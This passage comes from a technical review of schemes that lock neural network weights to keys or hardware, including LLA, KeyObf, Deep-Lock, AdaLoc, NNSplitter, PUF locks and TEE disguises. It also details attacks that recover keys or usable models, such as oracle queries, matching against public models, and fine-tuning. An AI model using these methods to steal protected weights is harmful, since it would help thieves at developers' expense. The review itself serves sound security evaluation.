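On average over ten random keys, LLA made the models unusable at every lock size. HPNN's sign flips, in their original form, usually did only slight damage.

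Li and colleagues report that 7,168 key bits add less than 0.1% to the computation. This is plausible because, with 2,048 protected neurons, the rotation takes 2,048², or about 4.2 million, multiplications per word fragment, compared with roughly 4 billion for the rest of a 4-billion-weight model. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of neurons, so protecting 8,192 would take 67 million, or about 1.7%, unless the accelerator uses one of the fast methods for Hadamard matrices. The lock with the lowest key recovery in the tests therefore adds more computation than the reported 0.1%, but the amount is still small.

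Li and colleagues tested attacks on the lock that assume access to an oracle revealing the model's full output scores, which is more than many public services provide. Their best attack represents each group's shuffle as a table of the estimated chances that each neuron belongs in each place. It adjusts the table by gradient descent until the locked model's predictions resemble the oracle's, then picks the most likely neuron for each place. This attack worked better than a genetic search, and better with an oracle than with only a dataset of text.

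Key fidelity, here the share of protected neurons that the attack puts back correctly, was at most 86% with 256 protected neurons and at most 38% with 8,192. Random guessing would get about 6%, because a random order of 16 values leaves one in place on average, so the attack learned a good deal about even the largest lock. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't restore the original model, which seems reasonable for the larger locks but less so for the one with 256 neurons. At 86% fidelity, about 36 neurons are out of place across 16 groups, or roughly one wrong swap per group. There are only 1,920 possible swaps within the groups, so an attacker could try each one and keep those that bring the model closer to the oracle.

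In another test, sign flips replaced the shuffle, while LLA's choice of neurons and its rotation stayed the same. Wrong keys did just as much damage, but the attack recovered up to 100% of the key bits, including every bit for Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B in several settings. The attack has to find only one number for each sign flip, but each place in a shuffled group of 16 has 16 candidates. These results are good evidence that shuffling is stronger than sign flipping, but they don't show how strong it is, because every attack was limited to 7,200 seconds on one Nvidia RTX A6000. A thief with a valuable model could use far more compute, such as a hundred rented GPUs for a month. The attack also had many more numbers to find for the larger locks within the same two hours, which probably explains some of the drop from 86% to 38%.

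The attack could also be improved. It chooses the neuron for each place separately, so it can put the same neuron in two places, which no real key does. A standard matching algorithm would prevent that.

### Replacing the locked part

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with enough computing power could do without the key by using distillation, which means training a replacement for the locked block to imitate the oracle. As the table shows, the locked feedforward part has 57 to 142 million weights, so the replacement is small compared with the model.

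The thief could probably retrain even less, because K only puts certain rows of the stored W_down in the wrong order and the rest of the file is correct. With 256 protected neurons in Minitron 4B, the misplaced rows contain about 790,000 weights, and with 8,192 they contain 25 million. Li and colleagues say that training with a wrong key can cost more than training from scratch. They give no experiment to support this, and it seems unlikely when more than 99% of the weights are in the right place.

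If the locked model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief can copy in the public model's feedforward part in place of the locked one. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the result would probably work nearly as well as the original. The thief could also recover the order of the locked rows by matching them to the public ones. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on permutation locks that rely on TEEs. LLA therefore suits models whose developers trained them from scratch and never released a related version.

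LLA also depends on the model having outliers. Li and colleagues expect it to work better on larger models, which tend to have more outliers, and say it is less effective on very small ones. The model's design also matters. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found values above 1,000 in Qwen3-235B-A22B, but the largest in Qwen3-Next, which adds a gating step to its attention, was 38.5. GPT-OSS had no such extreme values either. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS still had a few positions with consistently larger values than the rest, so there might be something for LLA to lock, but nobody has tested it on such designs. Developers have reasons to reduce outliers further, because models with fewer of them lose less accuracy when compressed to low-precision numbers.

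### LLA needs a different accelerator

Many AI accelerators multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of small units that pass numbers to their neighbours. LLA adds the switches at the array's output, where they pass values straight through for most of the model. When the array reaches the locked step, a control unit delays some outputs so that each group arrives together, and sets the switches according to the key. The lock also works on arrays that build up a result from several partial sums, because shuffling each partial sum in the same way and then adding them gives the same answer as shuffling the total. The 0.1% figure counts only arithmetic, not the chip area and power that the switches need.

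Li and colleagues list a TPM, a PUF and the layout of the chip as places that could store the key. But a TPM can't shuffle activations, and an ordinary GPU has no switches for it to control. On standard servers, software would have to reorder the values, or the stored rows, in ordinary memory. Encryption is therefore the better choice there, as it is with HPNN.

In the published scheme, the developer holds the key, and an accelerator containing the key serves as a licence to run all the developer's models. A deployer with suitable accelerators could instead lock a model after delivery. Re-keying would be quick because only the protected rows of W_down are reordered. For 2,048 neurons in Minitron 4B, those rows take up 12.6 megabytes at two bytes per weight. However, the accelerator would have to accept new keys, so the key could not be built into the chip's layout.

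### Splitting scale factors between the file and the key

KeyObf uses scaling and runs on ordinary hardware. Song, Wang and colleagues designed it for developers who ship models to customers' devices (*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, 2026).

KeyObf multiplies a layer's weights and biases by a secret factor α between 0.1 and 0.4, which scales the layer's output by α. A later coupling layer multiplies by 1/α to restore it. Many models for small devices use a version of ReLU that also cuts off values above some limit β, so KeyObf applies the cut-off again after restoring the scale. For example, if β is 6 and α is 0.25, an original value of 10 becomes 2.5, which passes the first cut-off unchanged. Multiplying by 4 restores it to 10, and the second cut-off reduces it to 6, as in the original network. This works only if α is at most 1. With α = 2, a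 value of 4 would become 8, the first cut-off would reduce it to 6, and halving it would give 3 instead of 4.

To add the key, KeyObf splits the restoring factor in two:

1/α = r_emb × r_key

The coupling layer's weights include the embedded factor r_emb. The key factor r_key, which is between 10 and 50, is not in the file. If α is 0.25 and r_key is 20, then r_emb is 0.2. Scaling by α reduces an activation of 3 to 0.75, the embedded factor reduces it to 0.15, and the key factor restores it to 3.

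The developer computes the key factors with HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key. The secret key is a 256-bit master key, and the message contains the factor's position and a random value for the model. The developer also derives a separate key for each user from the master key. Each user receives their own key and a credential, which is a list of the key factors encrypted with AES-GCM, so the developer can add a user without changing the model.

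KeyObf also disguises the model by giving operations random names, recording false layer sizes, adding dummy connections, and moving the weights from the model file into compiled code.

### KeyObf's results

Song and colleagues tested six image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Average accuracy was 71.39% before locking and 71.38% with the right key. Average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. The disguises caused almost all of that increase, since the average was still 390 milliseconds without the key factors.

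With a wrong key or no credential, the software does not run. A thief could remove that check, so Song and colleagues also tested the model with the check bypassed. The version without key factors worked normally, while full KeyObf gave useless output. The key factors did not hide the other weights, since a tool that inspects a running program extracted 48.9% of the weights with or without key factors.

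Song and colleagues then searched for the key factors for one network, ResNet56. The attacker had 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 guesses, and learned only how well each guess worked. The attack counted as a success if it reached 90% of the original accuracy.

| How the factors were shared | Number of factors | Successful attempts | Average accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole network | 1 | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
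| One for each of ten positions | 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| One for every 16 channels | 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| One for every 8 channels | 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| One for every 4 channels | 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| One for each channel | 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

A channel is the output of one filter. A simple grid search found the single factor after 53 guesses. Song and colleagues recommend many separate factors, which is sensible against this attacker. However, 2,000 guesses is a small number, and a thief who has extracted the network could adjust all 352 factors at once by gradient descent.

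### Estimating the scale factors from the weights

The 352 factors are also less independent than they look. All the channels at one position share the same α, so for any two of them

r_key,1 / r_key,2 = r_emb,2 / r_emb,1

The embedded factors are part of the weights. A thief who can read them knows every key factor at that position except for one common multiplier. This reduces the 352 unknowns to ten, and the search in the table succeeded every time with ten unknowns.

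The thief might not need to search. Each position has about 35 channels, whose key factors are random numbers between 10 and 50, a range that Song and colleagues assume the attacker knows. The largest of 35 such numbers is usually close to 49, and it belongs to the channel with the smallest embedded factor. If that embedded factor is 0.082, then 1/α is about 0.082 × 49, or 4.0, and α is about 0.25. Such estimates are typically within a few percent of the true value. In the more sensitive of two layouts, ResNet56 kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all the key factors were up to 4.8% too low or 3.2% too high, so the estimates would give the thief a working model or a very good starting point for a short search.

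The disguises make it harder for the thief to find the embedded factors. But the coupling layers that KeyObf inserts after a cut-off multiply every channel by the same number, which makes them easy to recognise once extracted. Using a different α for each channel would remove this shared multiplier, and the scaling would still cancel.

Even that wouldn't protect a fine-tuned version of a public model. Multiplying a neuron's weights by α changes their size but not their proportions. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes differences in size by dividing each neuron's weights by their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. A thief can use the same step to match locked neurons to public ones, then divide the locked length by the public length to estimate α. If a neuron has length 2.0 in the public model and 0.51 in the locked one, α is about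 0.255, and the coupling layer should multiply by about 3.9, whatever the key factor was.

### Keeping KeyObf's master key in an HSM

An HSM could easily hold the master key, because HMAC-SHA256 is a standard HSM operation and KeyObf uses the master key only when preparing a model or adding a user. ResNet56 needs 352 HMAC calculations for its key factors and one more for each user. In the published scheme the developer keeps the master key, but a deployer could hold it instead and treat each of its servers as a user. Each server's TPM could then seal its 32-byte user key.

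The deployer could then change the master key without retraining, by calculating new embedded factors and recompiling the software that contains them. An intruder on one server couldn't create credentials for others, because the master key would stay in the HSM. But the intruder could read the key factors from ordinary memory, where the server decrypts them to run the model, and use the same 352 numbers to unlock every copy of that version. Song and colleagues leave protecting the factors on the running device, and revoking them, to future work.

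## Adding a key to a trained model by withholding or encrypting some weights

LLA and KeyObf leave most of a model's weights readable, but in the wrong order or at the wrong scale. A lock added after training can instead encrypt weights or remove some of them from the file.

### Deep-Lock and the AES substitution table

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, lock every parameter (weight or bias) of a finished network separately. The model's owner chooses a master key, and a key schedule, a procedure that expands a short key into a longer one, produces a key k_i for each parameter w_i. The file then stores

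w_i′ = S(w_i ⊕ k_i)

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and S is the S-box, a fixed public table that the AES cipher uses to replace one byte with another. For example, a parameter byte of 60 and a key byte of 95 combine to give 99, which the table replaces with 251. To unlock the parameter, software looks up 251 in the inverse table and combines the resulting 99 with 95 to get 60.

In the published scheme, the owner sells licences to customers, and a TPM in the customer's device can hold the master key. The software unlocks the parameters for every query, so that an unlocked model doesn't stay in memory between queries.

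Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested three image classifiers with 86,166, 180,438 and 1,250,858 parameters. The right key restored the original accuracy, and 100 random wrong keys gave accuracy no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the locked networks on a tenth of the training data didn't help recover the accuracy either. Unlocking added little time for the two smaller networks but noticeably more for the largest.

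Low accuracy with a wrong key is expected, because a wrong key turns each parameter into essentially random bits. If the parameters are 32-bit floating-point numbers, about half of them end up with a magnitude above 2, and many are astronomically large, whereas trained weights are usually well below 1. The low accuracy shows that the lock damages the model, but it doesn't show how hard the lock is to undo.

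### How Deep-Lock differs from standard encryption

The S-box adds no secrecy in Deep-Lock because anyone can apply the inverse table to the stored parameters and recover w_i ⊕ k_i. The protection therefore depends entirely on whether the keys k_i look random. Full AES applies the S-box in at least ten rounds, and between those applications it mixes in key material and spreads each byte's influence across a 16-byte block. Counter mode, like Deep-Lock, combines data with a stream of key bits by exclusive-or, but it runs all of AES to produce that stream.

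Deep-Lock takes its stream from AES's key schedule, whose purpose is to supply the cipher's rounds. With a 128-bit key, the schedule produces 176 bytes, while the smallest test network needs about 345,000. Alam and Mukhopadhyay don't explain how they extended it. If the schedule simply continues by the same rule, then for three of every four parameters

k_i = k_(i−1) ⊕ k_(i−4)

If a thief undoes the S-box on those three parameters and XORs the results, the keys cancel, leaving w_i ⊕ w_(i−1) ⊕ w_(i−4). Worse, a thief who already knows four consecutive parameters, such as zero biases or part of a layer copied from a public model, can recover 16 consecutive bytes of the schedule and use them to compute the rest, including the master key. If the schedule restarts every 176 bytes, parameters 44 places apart share a key, which is just as serious.

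Standard encryption avoids these problems, whether it covers whole tensors, as in the format of Zhu and colleagues, or individual neurons. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the neurons of language models with AES in counter mode. It treats the deployer as the adversary, so the developer gives each deployer keys only for the neurons needed for its permitted tasks. Accuracy fell below 25% on forbidden tasks and dropped by at most 2% on permitted ones.

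Unlocking at every query adds little protection on an ordinary server, because an attacker with root access needs to copy the released master key only once. It is also slow for large models. Decrypting a 14-gigabyte language model takes 2.5 seconds at the 5.6 gigabytes per second of the server processor described earlier, and the decrypted weights then have to stay in memory while the model generates its answer. A deployer can apply Deep-Lock with its own key after delivery, but standard encryption also allows this.

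### AdaLoc removes weights and uses them as the key

AdaLoc, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, propose, removes a small set of influential weights from a trained model. The removed weights are themselves the key:

κ = {(i, v_i) : i ∈ I}

Here I is the set of protected positions, and v_i is the weight that belongs at position i. Locking sets all those weights to zero, and unlocking writes them back. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not a cryptographic key.

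AdaLoc chooses the weights by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's or filter's weights and taking the 5% of neurons or filters with the highest sums in each layer. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1) scores 3, and one with (0.5, 0.5) scores 1. This method needs no data or training. Removing the key reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 1.2%. It also reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model, at sorting news articles into four categories from 87.2% to 25.3%. Guessing would score about 1% and 25%.

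The key is large. The image classifier ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, so a key made of 5% of them takes up 12 megabytes at four bytes per weight. For a language model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, a 5% key takes up 700 megabytes. AdaLoc also disconnects the chosen neurons from the next layer, and including those connections in the key would nearly double its size.

The deployer has to protect a list of this size with envelope encryption. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the weights in a TEE, where trusted applications typically have about 10 megabytes of memory, and storing them at half precision if necessary. The positions can stay outside the TEE, because the zeros in the locked file already reveal them. The TEE also has to do the protected neurons' arithmetic, because if it writes the weights back into ordinary memory, an attacker with root can copy the complete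 model.

### Why fine-tuning breaks other locks

Suppose a tiny model computes y = (a + c)x with a = 3 and c = 1, which gives 4x. The lock removes a from the file, so the remaining model computes only x. The owner then wants the model to compute 6x.

If the owner trains the locked file, gradient descent changes a and c equally, and might end at a = 2.5 and c = 3.5. The file then computes 6x without the key, and restoring the old value of a incorrectly gives 6.5x. With AdaLoc, the owner restores a first and then trains only a, which ends at 5. Removing a again leaves a file that computes only x.

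Wang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-152 trained to recognize handwritten digits. They locked it with four methods, then fine-tuned it on three other image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AdvParams perturbs selected weights, and CoreLocker disables influential channels. NNSplitter also changes selected weights, but far fewer than AdaLoc removes.

| Lock | CIFAR-100, with key | CIFAR-100, without key | CIFAR-10, without key | Fashion-MNIST, without key |
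|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% | 91.80% | 87.19% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% | 93.40% | 90.29% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% | 80.07% | 81.71% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% | 10.00% | 10.01% |

The results show that a lock can disappear when someone trains the locked file and doesn't lock it again. The older locks can still be used with models that change, because an owner can unlock the model, fine-tune all of it and apply a new lock. In the tiny model, training both values from the unlocked state gives a = 4 and c = 2, and removing a leaves 2x, which is still wrong. But c has changed, so every user needs a new file.

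AdaLoc avoids this because everything outside the key stays fixed. The owner sends only the new key, which is 700 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes for the language model above. The smaller update helps a developer with many customers a lot, but it matters less to a deployer that updates only its own servers.

Confining the training to the key can also make the updated model worse. On TweetEval, a test of judging the sentiment of tweets, DeBERTa reached 66.2% accuracy with AdaLoc and 74.5% with full fine-tuning, while RoBERTa reached 67.45% and 73.5%. On CIFAR-100, however, AdaLoc came within a percentage point of full fine-tuning for one network and beat it for two others, while training a random 5% of the neurons did much worse. Wang and colleagues describe AdaLoc's results as fully comparable to full fine-tuning, which overstates the TweetEval results. They acknowledge that they haven't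 tested models that generate text.

In a simulated theft, the thief fine-tuned the locked file with 20% of the training data and reached at most 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Even a simple classifier trained from scratch on the same 12,000 Fashion-MNIST images should exceed 80%, so the attack was probably far from the best available.

If the owner started from a public model and put every change in the key, the remaining 95% of the file is identical to the public version. A thief who fills the gaps with the public weights gets only the public model. AdaLoc therefore protects a fine-tuned public model better than LLA or KeyObf do. A leaked key is harder to deal with, because the rest of the file never changes. If later updates are small, the old key probably works fairly well with the new version.

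### NNSplitter needs a much smaller key

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) damages a model as much as possible while changing as few weights as possible. A program trained by reinforcement learning picks influential filters, and an optimiser finds harmful new values for a few of their weights. The new values stay within 95% of the model's normal range, so that they don't stand out.

The key is small because NNSplitter changes only weights close to a single value, c. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, c is −0.0012, and the changed weights were all within 0.00008 of it. An authorised device can replace every changed weight with c, so it needs to store only c and the positions of those weights.

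| Network and dataset | Weights changed | Accuracy before locking | Locked | Same number of weights chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 275 of 11.17 million | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 876 of 28.15 million | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | 447 of 2.25 million | 74.29% | 1.00% | 50.92% |

The key restored the networks to within 0.01 percentage points of their original accuracy. Each position among 11 million weights takes three bytes, so the key for ResNet-18 takes about 830 bytes, whereas AdaLoc's 5% would take about 2.2 megabytes for the same network. NNSplitter's key is still too large for a TPM to seal directly, but it fits easily in a TEE. The damaged weights stay in ordinary memory, and most of the arithmetic runs outside the TEE, which corrects the affected channels. Unlike AdaLoc's positions, NNSplitter's must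 stay secret, because anyone who knows them can set those weights to zero, which is close to c.

A thief may not need the positions, since almost all the other weights are correct. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the locked VGG-11 with 10% of the training data, and its accuracy rose from 10.78% to 48.75%. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *LoREnc* that fine-tuning with 1,000 examples undid NNSplitter on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model's score for how well its images match their captions returned to the original 0.267.

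LoREnc itself withholds a different part of the model. It splits each weight matrix as

W = W̃ + L

where L is the closest approximation to W that is the product of two thin matrices, here with only four columns and four rows. The public file contains W̃, and the key supplies the missing part along with a LoRA adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, L takes 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% of the original. Removing it raised Llama 3's perplexity by 8,793, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among thousands of equally likely word fragments. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, Stable Diffusion's score rose only from 0.118 to 0.159, though it reached 0.231 with 100,000. Running the model with the key took less than 1% more computation.

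Encrypting the withheld weights with AES protects them well, but a thief may be able to do without them, depending on the weights left in the file. Nobody has proved that doing so is hard. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) similarly criticizes existing schemes for releasing protected weights because their security claims rest on informal assumptions or experiments.

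### Keys for devices without a TPM

Physically unclonable functions can supply a key on hardware that has no security chip. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 designs that need only software. Some read the start-up values of memory cells, so the device has to derive its key when it boots. Others cause small errors while the device is running, for example by refreshing its memory less often, and can produce a key whenever the model loads. In the start-up designs, repeated readings of the same device reportedly differ in anywhere from none to almost 10% of their bits.

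Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, use a PUF to tie a model to one industrial machine. For each selected weight w, the software chooses a random challenge c and stores

p = w ⊕ f(c)

where f(c) is the machine's response. It also stores the challenge and the weight's position. When the model loads, the machine answers the challenges again and recovers the weights. A cloned machine gives different answers and gets the wrong weights.

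Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypted part of one layer in each of four small networks. Encrypting 5% of the layer's weights reduced accuracy significantly, and they consider about 20% enough. They didn't measure speed, because they simulated the PUF.

Giving each encrypted weight its own challenge adds 12 bytes per weight, three times the size of an ordinary 32-bit weight. Encrypting 20% of a layer with 100,352 weights therefore adds about 0.24 megabytes. Dorfmeister and colleagues give 2.3 mebibytes, which seems to be a factor of ten too high.

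Noise would be a bigger problem with a real PUF. If 3% of response bits are wrong, about 62% of 32-bit weights contain at least one error, and flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. Deriving one 256-bit key with error correction and encrypting the weights with AES would be simpler. With either method, an attacker who can run software on the machine can query the PUF or copy the decrypted weights from memory. Dorfmeister and colleagues consider only attackers who have the file but can't use the machine.

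A PUF also can't protect a model if the locking scheme is weak. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a scheme that uses PUF bits to swap neighbouring columns of weights. The attack tried both values of each bit and kept the one that gave better accuracy on 5,000 labelled images. In about seven minutes, and without attacking the PUF, it recovered 85% of the key bits and raised the network's accuracy from 58% to 93%, compared with 96% originally.

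### Locks based on clock cycles and number formats

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) also describes ways to derive encryption keys from a GPU's behaviour. One method counts the clock cycles the GPU takes to do a series of additions. Another hashes the GPU's rounding errors, but these also change with the version of the machine-learning software, so a routine update could lock out the deployer.

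The clock count has at most 20 bits, so trying every value against an AES-encrypted ResNet-18 would take about 87 hours on one processor core, according to Clifford and colleagues' measurements. They make guessing slower by transforming the weights before encryption, so that a wrong key produces numbers that look like ordinary weights. The thief then has to run the model to check each guess, which raises the total to about 379 hours. But for some GPU models, every unit has the same count, and some different GPU models, such as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, also share a count. A thief can therefore measure it on a similar GPU instead of guessing. If the deployer has a TPM, a random 256-bit key held in it is far better.

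Their other locks have no secret. They rely on differences in which number formats a chip supports, or in whether it can skip zero weights to save time. Fine-tuning makes the model work in an authorised configuration a and fail in an unauthorised one u, by minimising

L(f_a(x), y) + λ(ε − L(f_u(x), y))²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the unauthorised loss towards a high target ε, which is 5 in the experiments.

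In a test of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a lock that authorised 32-bit numbers but not an 8-bit floating-point format gave 90% accuracy with 32-bit numbers and 25% with the 8-bit format. A lock that authorised one 8-bit format but not another failed, with 47% accuracy in the authorised format and 41% in the other. In every successful test of number formats, the authorised format was the more precise one. A thief can convert the weights to 32-bit numbers, which nearly all AI chips support, though the model then uses more memory and runs more slowly.

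Clifford and colleagues measured the overhead of this kind of emulation on an Nvidia A6000 with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. They tested only the stage in which the model reads its prompt.

| Lock | Time with hardware support | Time with emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 584 ms | 1,098 ms |
| Sparsity | 436 ms | 830 ms |

Running at half speed would deter few thieves from using a valuable model. The penalty may be even smaller for more typical models, because the sparsity test used matrices in which 99.5% of the weights were zero.

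For image classifiers locked against the removal of 5% or 25% of their weights, retraining didn't restore the accuracy that an unlocked model has after the same removal. With a lock against removing 50%, retraining for about five passes through the training data recovered most of it. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy with far less computation than retraining. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own. The format and sparsity locks also have no key that a deployer could replace after a theft, and anyone who buys the same type of chip can run the stolen model at full speed.

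## Recovering the key, or the model without the key

A thief with a locked model can look for the key, or for weights that work without it. The attacks in this section use the locked weights, a related public model, some training data or the outputs of a working copy. None of them attacks the security chip, so they can succeed even if the chip never releases its key.

### With only the locked weights

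*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* describes an attack on TaylorMLP, a way to publish a language model that anyone can run, but up to eight times more slowly than the original. TaylorMLP has no key. It replaces each weight w in the feedforward parts with several terms of a Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a function near a chosen point. Each term multiplies w by a different derivative of the nonlinear function σ at a hidden value t:

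Θ₁ = w σ′(t)  and  Θ₂ = w σ″(t) / 2

Dividing one term by the other cancels w and leaves an equation in t alone. Suppose σ(t) is t³ and the file contains Θ₁ = 24 and Θ₂ = 12. Then Θ₁ is 3wt² and Θ₂ is 3wt, so t is 24/12 = 2 and w is 12/6 = 2.

The method is the same for real models, but their functions need a numerical solver. In six models with up to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered 99.76% to 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest model took under ten minutes on a desktop processor and cost an estimated 22 cents.

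The same paper proposes formal tests for such schemes. An attacker should be unable to recover the weights, or to run the model more efficiently than the released version allows. In the most demanding test, the attacker knows two models and must identify which one a released file came from. Standard encryption has to pass a similar test. HPNN would fail the paper's version immediately, because negating a row leaves the magnitude of every weight unchanged.

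Other schemes disguise the weights for machines that have a TEE but an unprotected GPU. The TEE keeps the key and does the lighter computation, while the GPU multiplies by the disguised weights. In the published schemes, the developer controls the key and the attacker is the device's owner. If a deployer used such a scheme on its own servers, an intruder with root on the host would see the same disguised weights as the device's owner does in those schemes.

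Early versions scaled and shuffled the columns of each weight matrix. Neither step changes a column's direction, so a thief can match the columns to those of a related public model, as with LLA and KeyObf. An attack called ArrowMatch did this in 2025, and its designers proposed ArrowCloak as a defence. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column before shuffling, so that column wᵢ becomes

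pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this defence in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, using only the disguised weights and the public model. Suppose two public columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the disguised columns are (0, 2, 5) and (3, 0, 7). Both disguised columns point mostly along the third coordinate, so their directions no longer match the public ones well. But this shared direction reveals v. If the attacker ignores the third coordinate, (0, 2) matches the direction of (0, 1), and (3, 0) matches that of (1, 0).

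In a real matrix, the attacker uses singular value decomposition to find v, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the columns. They remove v, match the columns, and estimate each column's scale and multiple of v. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack returned 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original positions. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

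Liu and colleagues also tried hiding the columns with many secret vectors instead of one. On the language model BERT, agreement with the original fell from 95.53% with 64 vectors to 48.05% with 512. The task has two possible answers, so 48% is no better than guessing. However, for a 768-by-768 matrix, undoing the effect of 512 vectors takes about 786,000 multiplications per word fragment. Multiplying by the matrix takes about 590,000, so the TEE would do less work if it computed the layer itself without the GPU.

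ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. According to Liu and colleagues, they only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors, using quantities that lack the randomness the problem requires.

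### With several disguised copies and a little data

Zhou and colleagues, in their 2026 study of TEE-based locks, show that seven published schemes all fit one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a small fraction of the weights, L adds a low-rank mask (one built from a few vectors, as in ArrowCloak), D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. NNSplitter, for example, uses only S. Combining these steps in any order gives another case of the same formula, so using more of them adds little. The study doesn't include HPNN's sign flips, but they also fit the formula because they amount to a D whose entries are all 1 or −1.

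Many of these schemes change the disguise every few rounds to limit what an attacker can learn. The Collapse attack exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights.

Suppose an attacker takes 32 columns from each of two copies, and each copy's mask uses two vectors. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, together they span 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 dimensions. Each column in the second set without a partner in the first adds one more dimension. The attacker can swap columns in and out until the total falls to 36, then use the same test to pair individual columns. With the columns of four copies in a common order, the attacker can separate the masks from the weights. They then match what remains to the public model and fine-tune it on at most 1% of the original amount of training data, labelled by querying the running model.

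Zhou and colleagues report recovering close copies of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They also propose two new disguises that mix columns or rows together. These reduced the stolen model's accuracy to about what an attacker could get without seeing the weights. They tested the disguises only against the original attack and acknowledge that an attacker could adapt it.

### With a tenth of the training data

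A thief with training data can fine-tune the locked file. Alam and Mukhopadhyay compare Deep-Lock with HPNN on this attack, assuming the thief has 10% of the training data. Fine-tuning restored the HPNN model to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, while the Deep-Lock model did no better than random guessing on any dataset. The HPNN figures come from Chakraborty and colleagues, who had presented their results as evidence that HPNN resists fine-tuning.

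An HPNN file is a good starting point for retraining without the key because each row of weights is correct except perhaps for its sign. A filter that should respond to a change from dark to light might respond to a change from light to dark instead, but that filter is still useful for recognising images, and later layers can adapt to it with a little training.

The weights in a Deep-Lock file are not a useful starting point for training. If the key bits are truly random, any stored value could have come from any original value. The enormous values mentioned earlier can also overflow the computer's number format as soon as the network runs, or produce gradients too extreme to train with.

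A thief with 6,000 MNIST digits, a tenth of that dataset, would do far better by deleting Deep-Lock's scrambled weights than by starting from them. A small network trained from scratch on those digits should exceed 95% accuracy. The test therefore shows that the file is useless to the thief, which is what a lock should achieve, but it doesn't show that the thief can't get a good model from the data.

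The same comparison applies to HPNN's results. A network trained from scratch on 6,000 Fashion-MNIST images could also reach 82.43% accuracy, so that result doesn't show the locked file helped. The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying, because 78.53% is high for a simple network trained on only 5,000 images.

The problem is greater when a lock leaves most of the weights intact. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research institute that works on neural networks tied to industrial machines, calls fine-tuning a major threat to partly encrypted models.

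### Reading HPNN's key from a working copy

A thief can recover HPNN's key exactly if they have the locked file and oracle access, which means they can send any input to a working copy and see its numerical output scores. Li and colleagues presented this attack at the Design Automation Conference in 2024.

A sign flip changes only which side of its boundary a ReLU neuron is active on. The boundary, which is the set of inputs where the neuron's value z is zero, stays in place. The attacker can test the two sides as follows.

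1. Using the file, the attacker finds two inputs that give z opposite signs, then repeatedly halves the gap between them until z is almost exactly zero.
2. They calculate a small change to the input that alters z for this neuron and for no other neuron in the same layer.
3. They query the working copy at the boundary and a small step to either side. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is active.

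The neuron from the earlier HPNN example has stored weights (−2, 1) and a stored bias of −0.5. These give z = 0 at the input (0, 0.5), 0.1 at (0, 0.6) and −0.1 at (0, 0.4). Suppose the working copy's output is the same at (0, 0.6) as at (0, 0.5), but different at (0, 0.4). The neuron is then active where the stored values would make it inactive, so its key bit is 1.

The attack takes three queries per key bit. In the simplest network tested, it took exactly three per bit plus another 60, presumably to check the result. The attacker starts with the first layer because finding a boundary in a later layer requires the key bits of all earlier layers.

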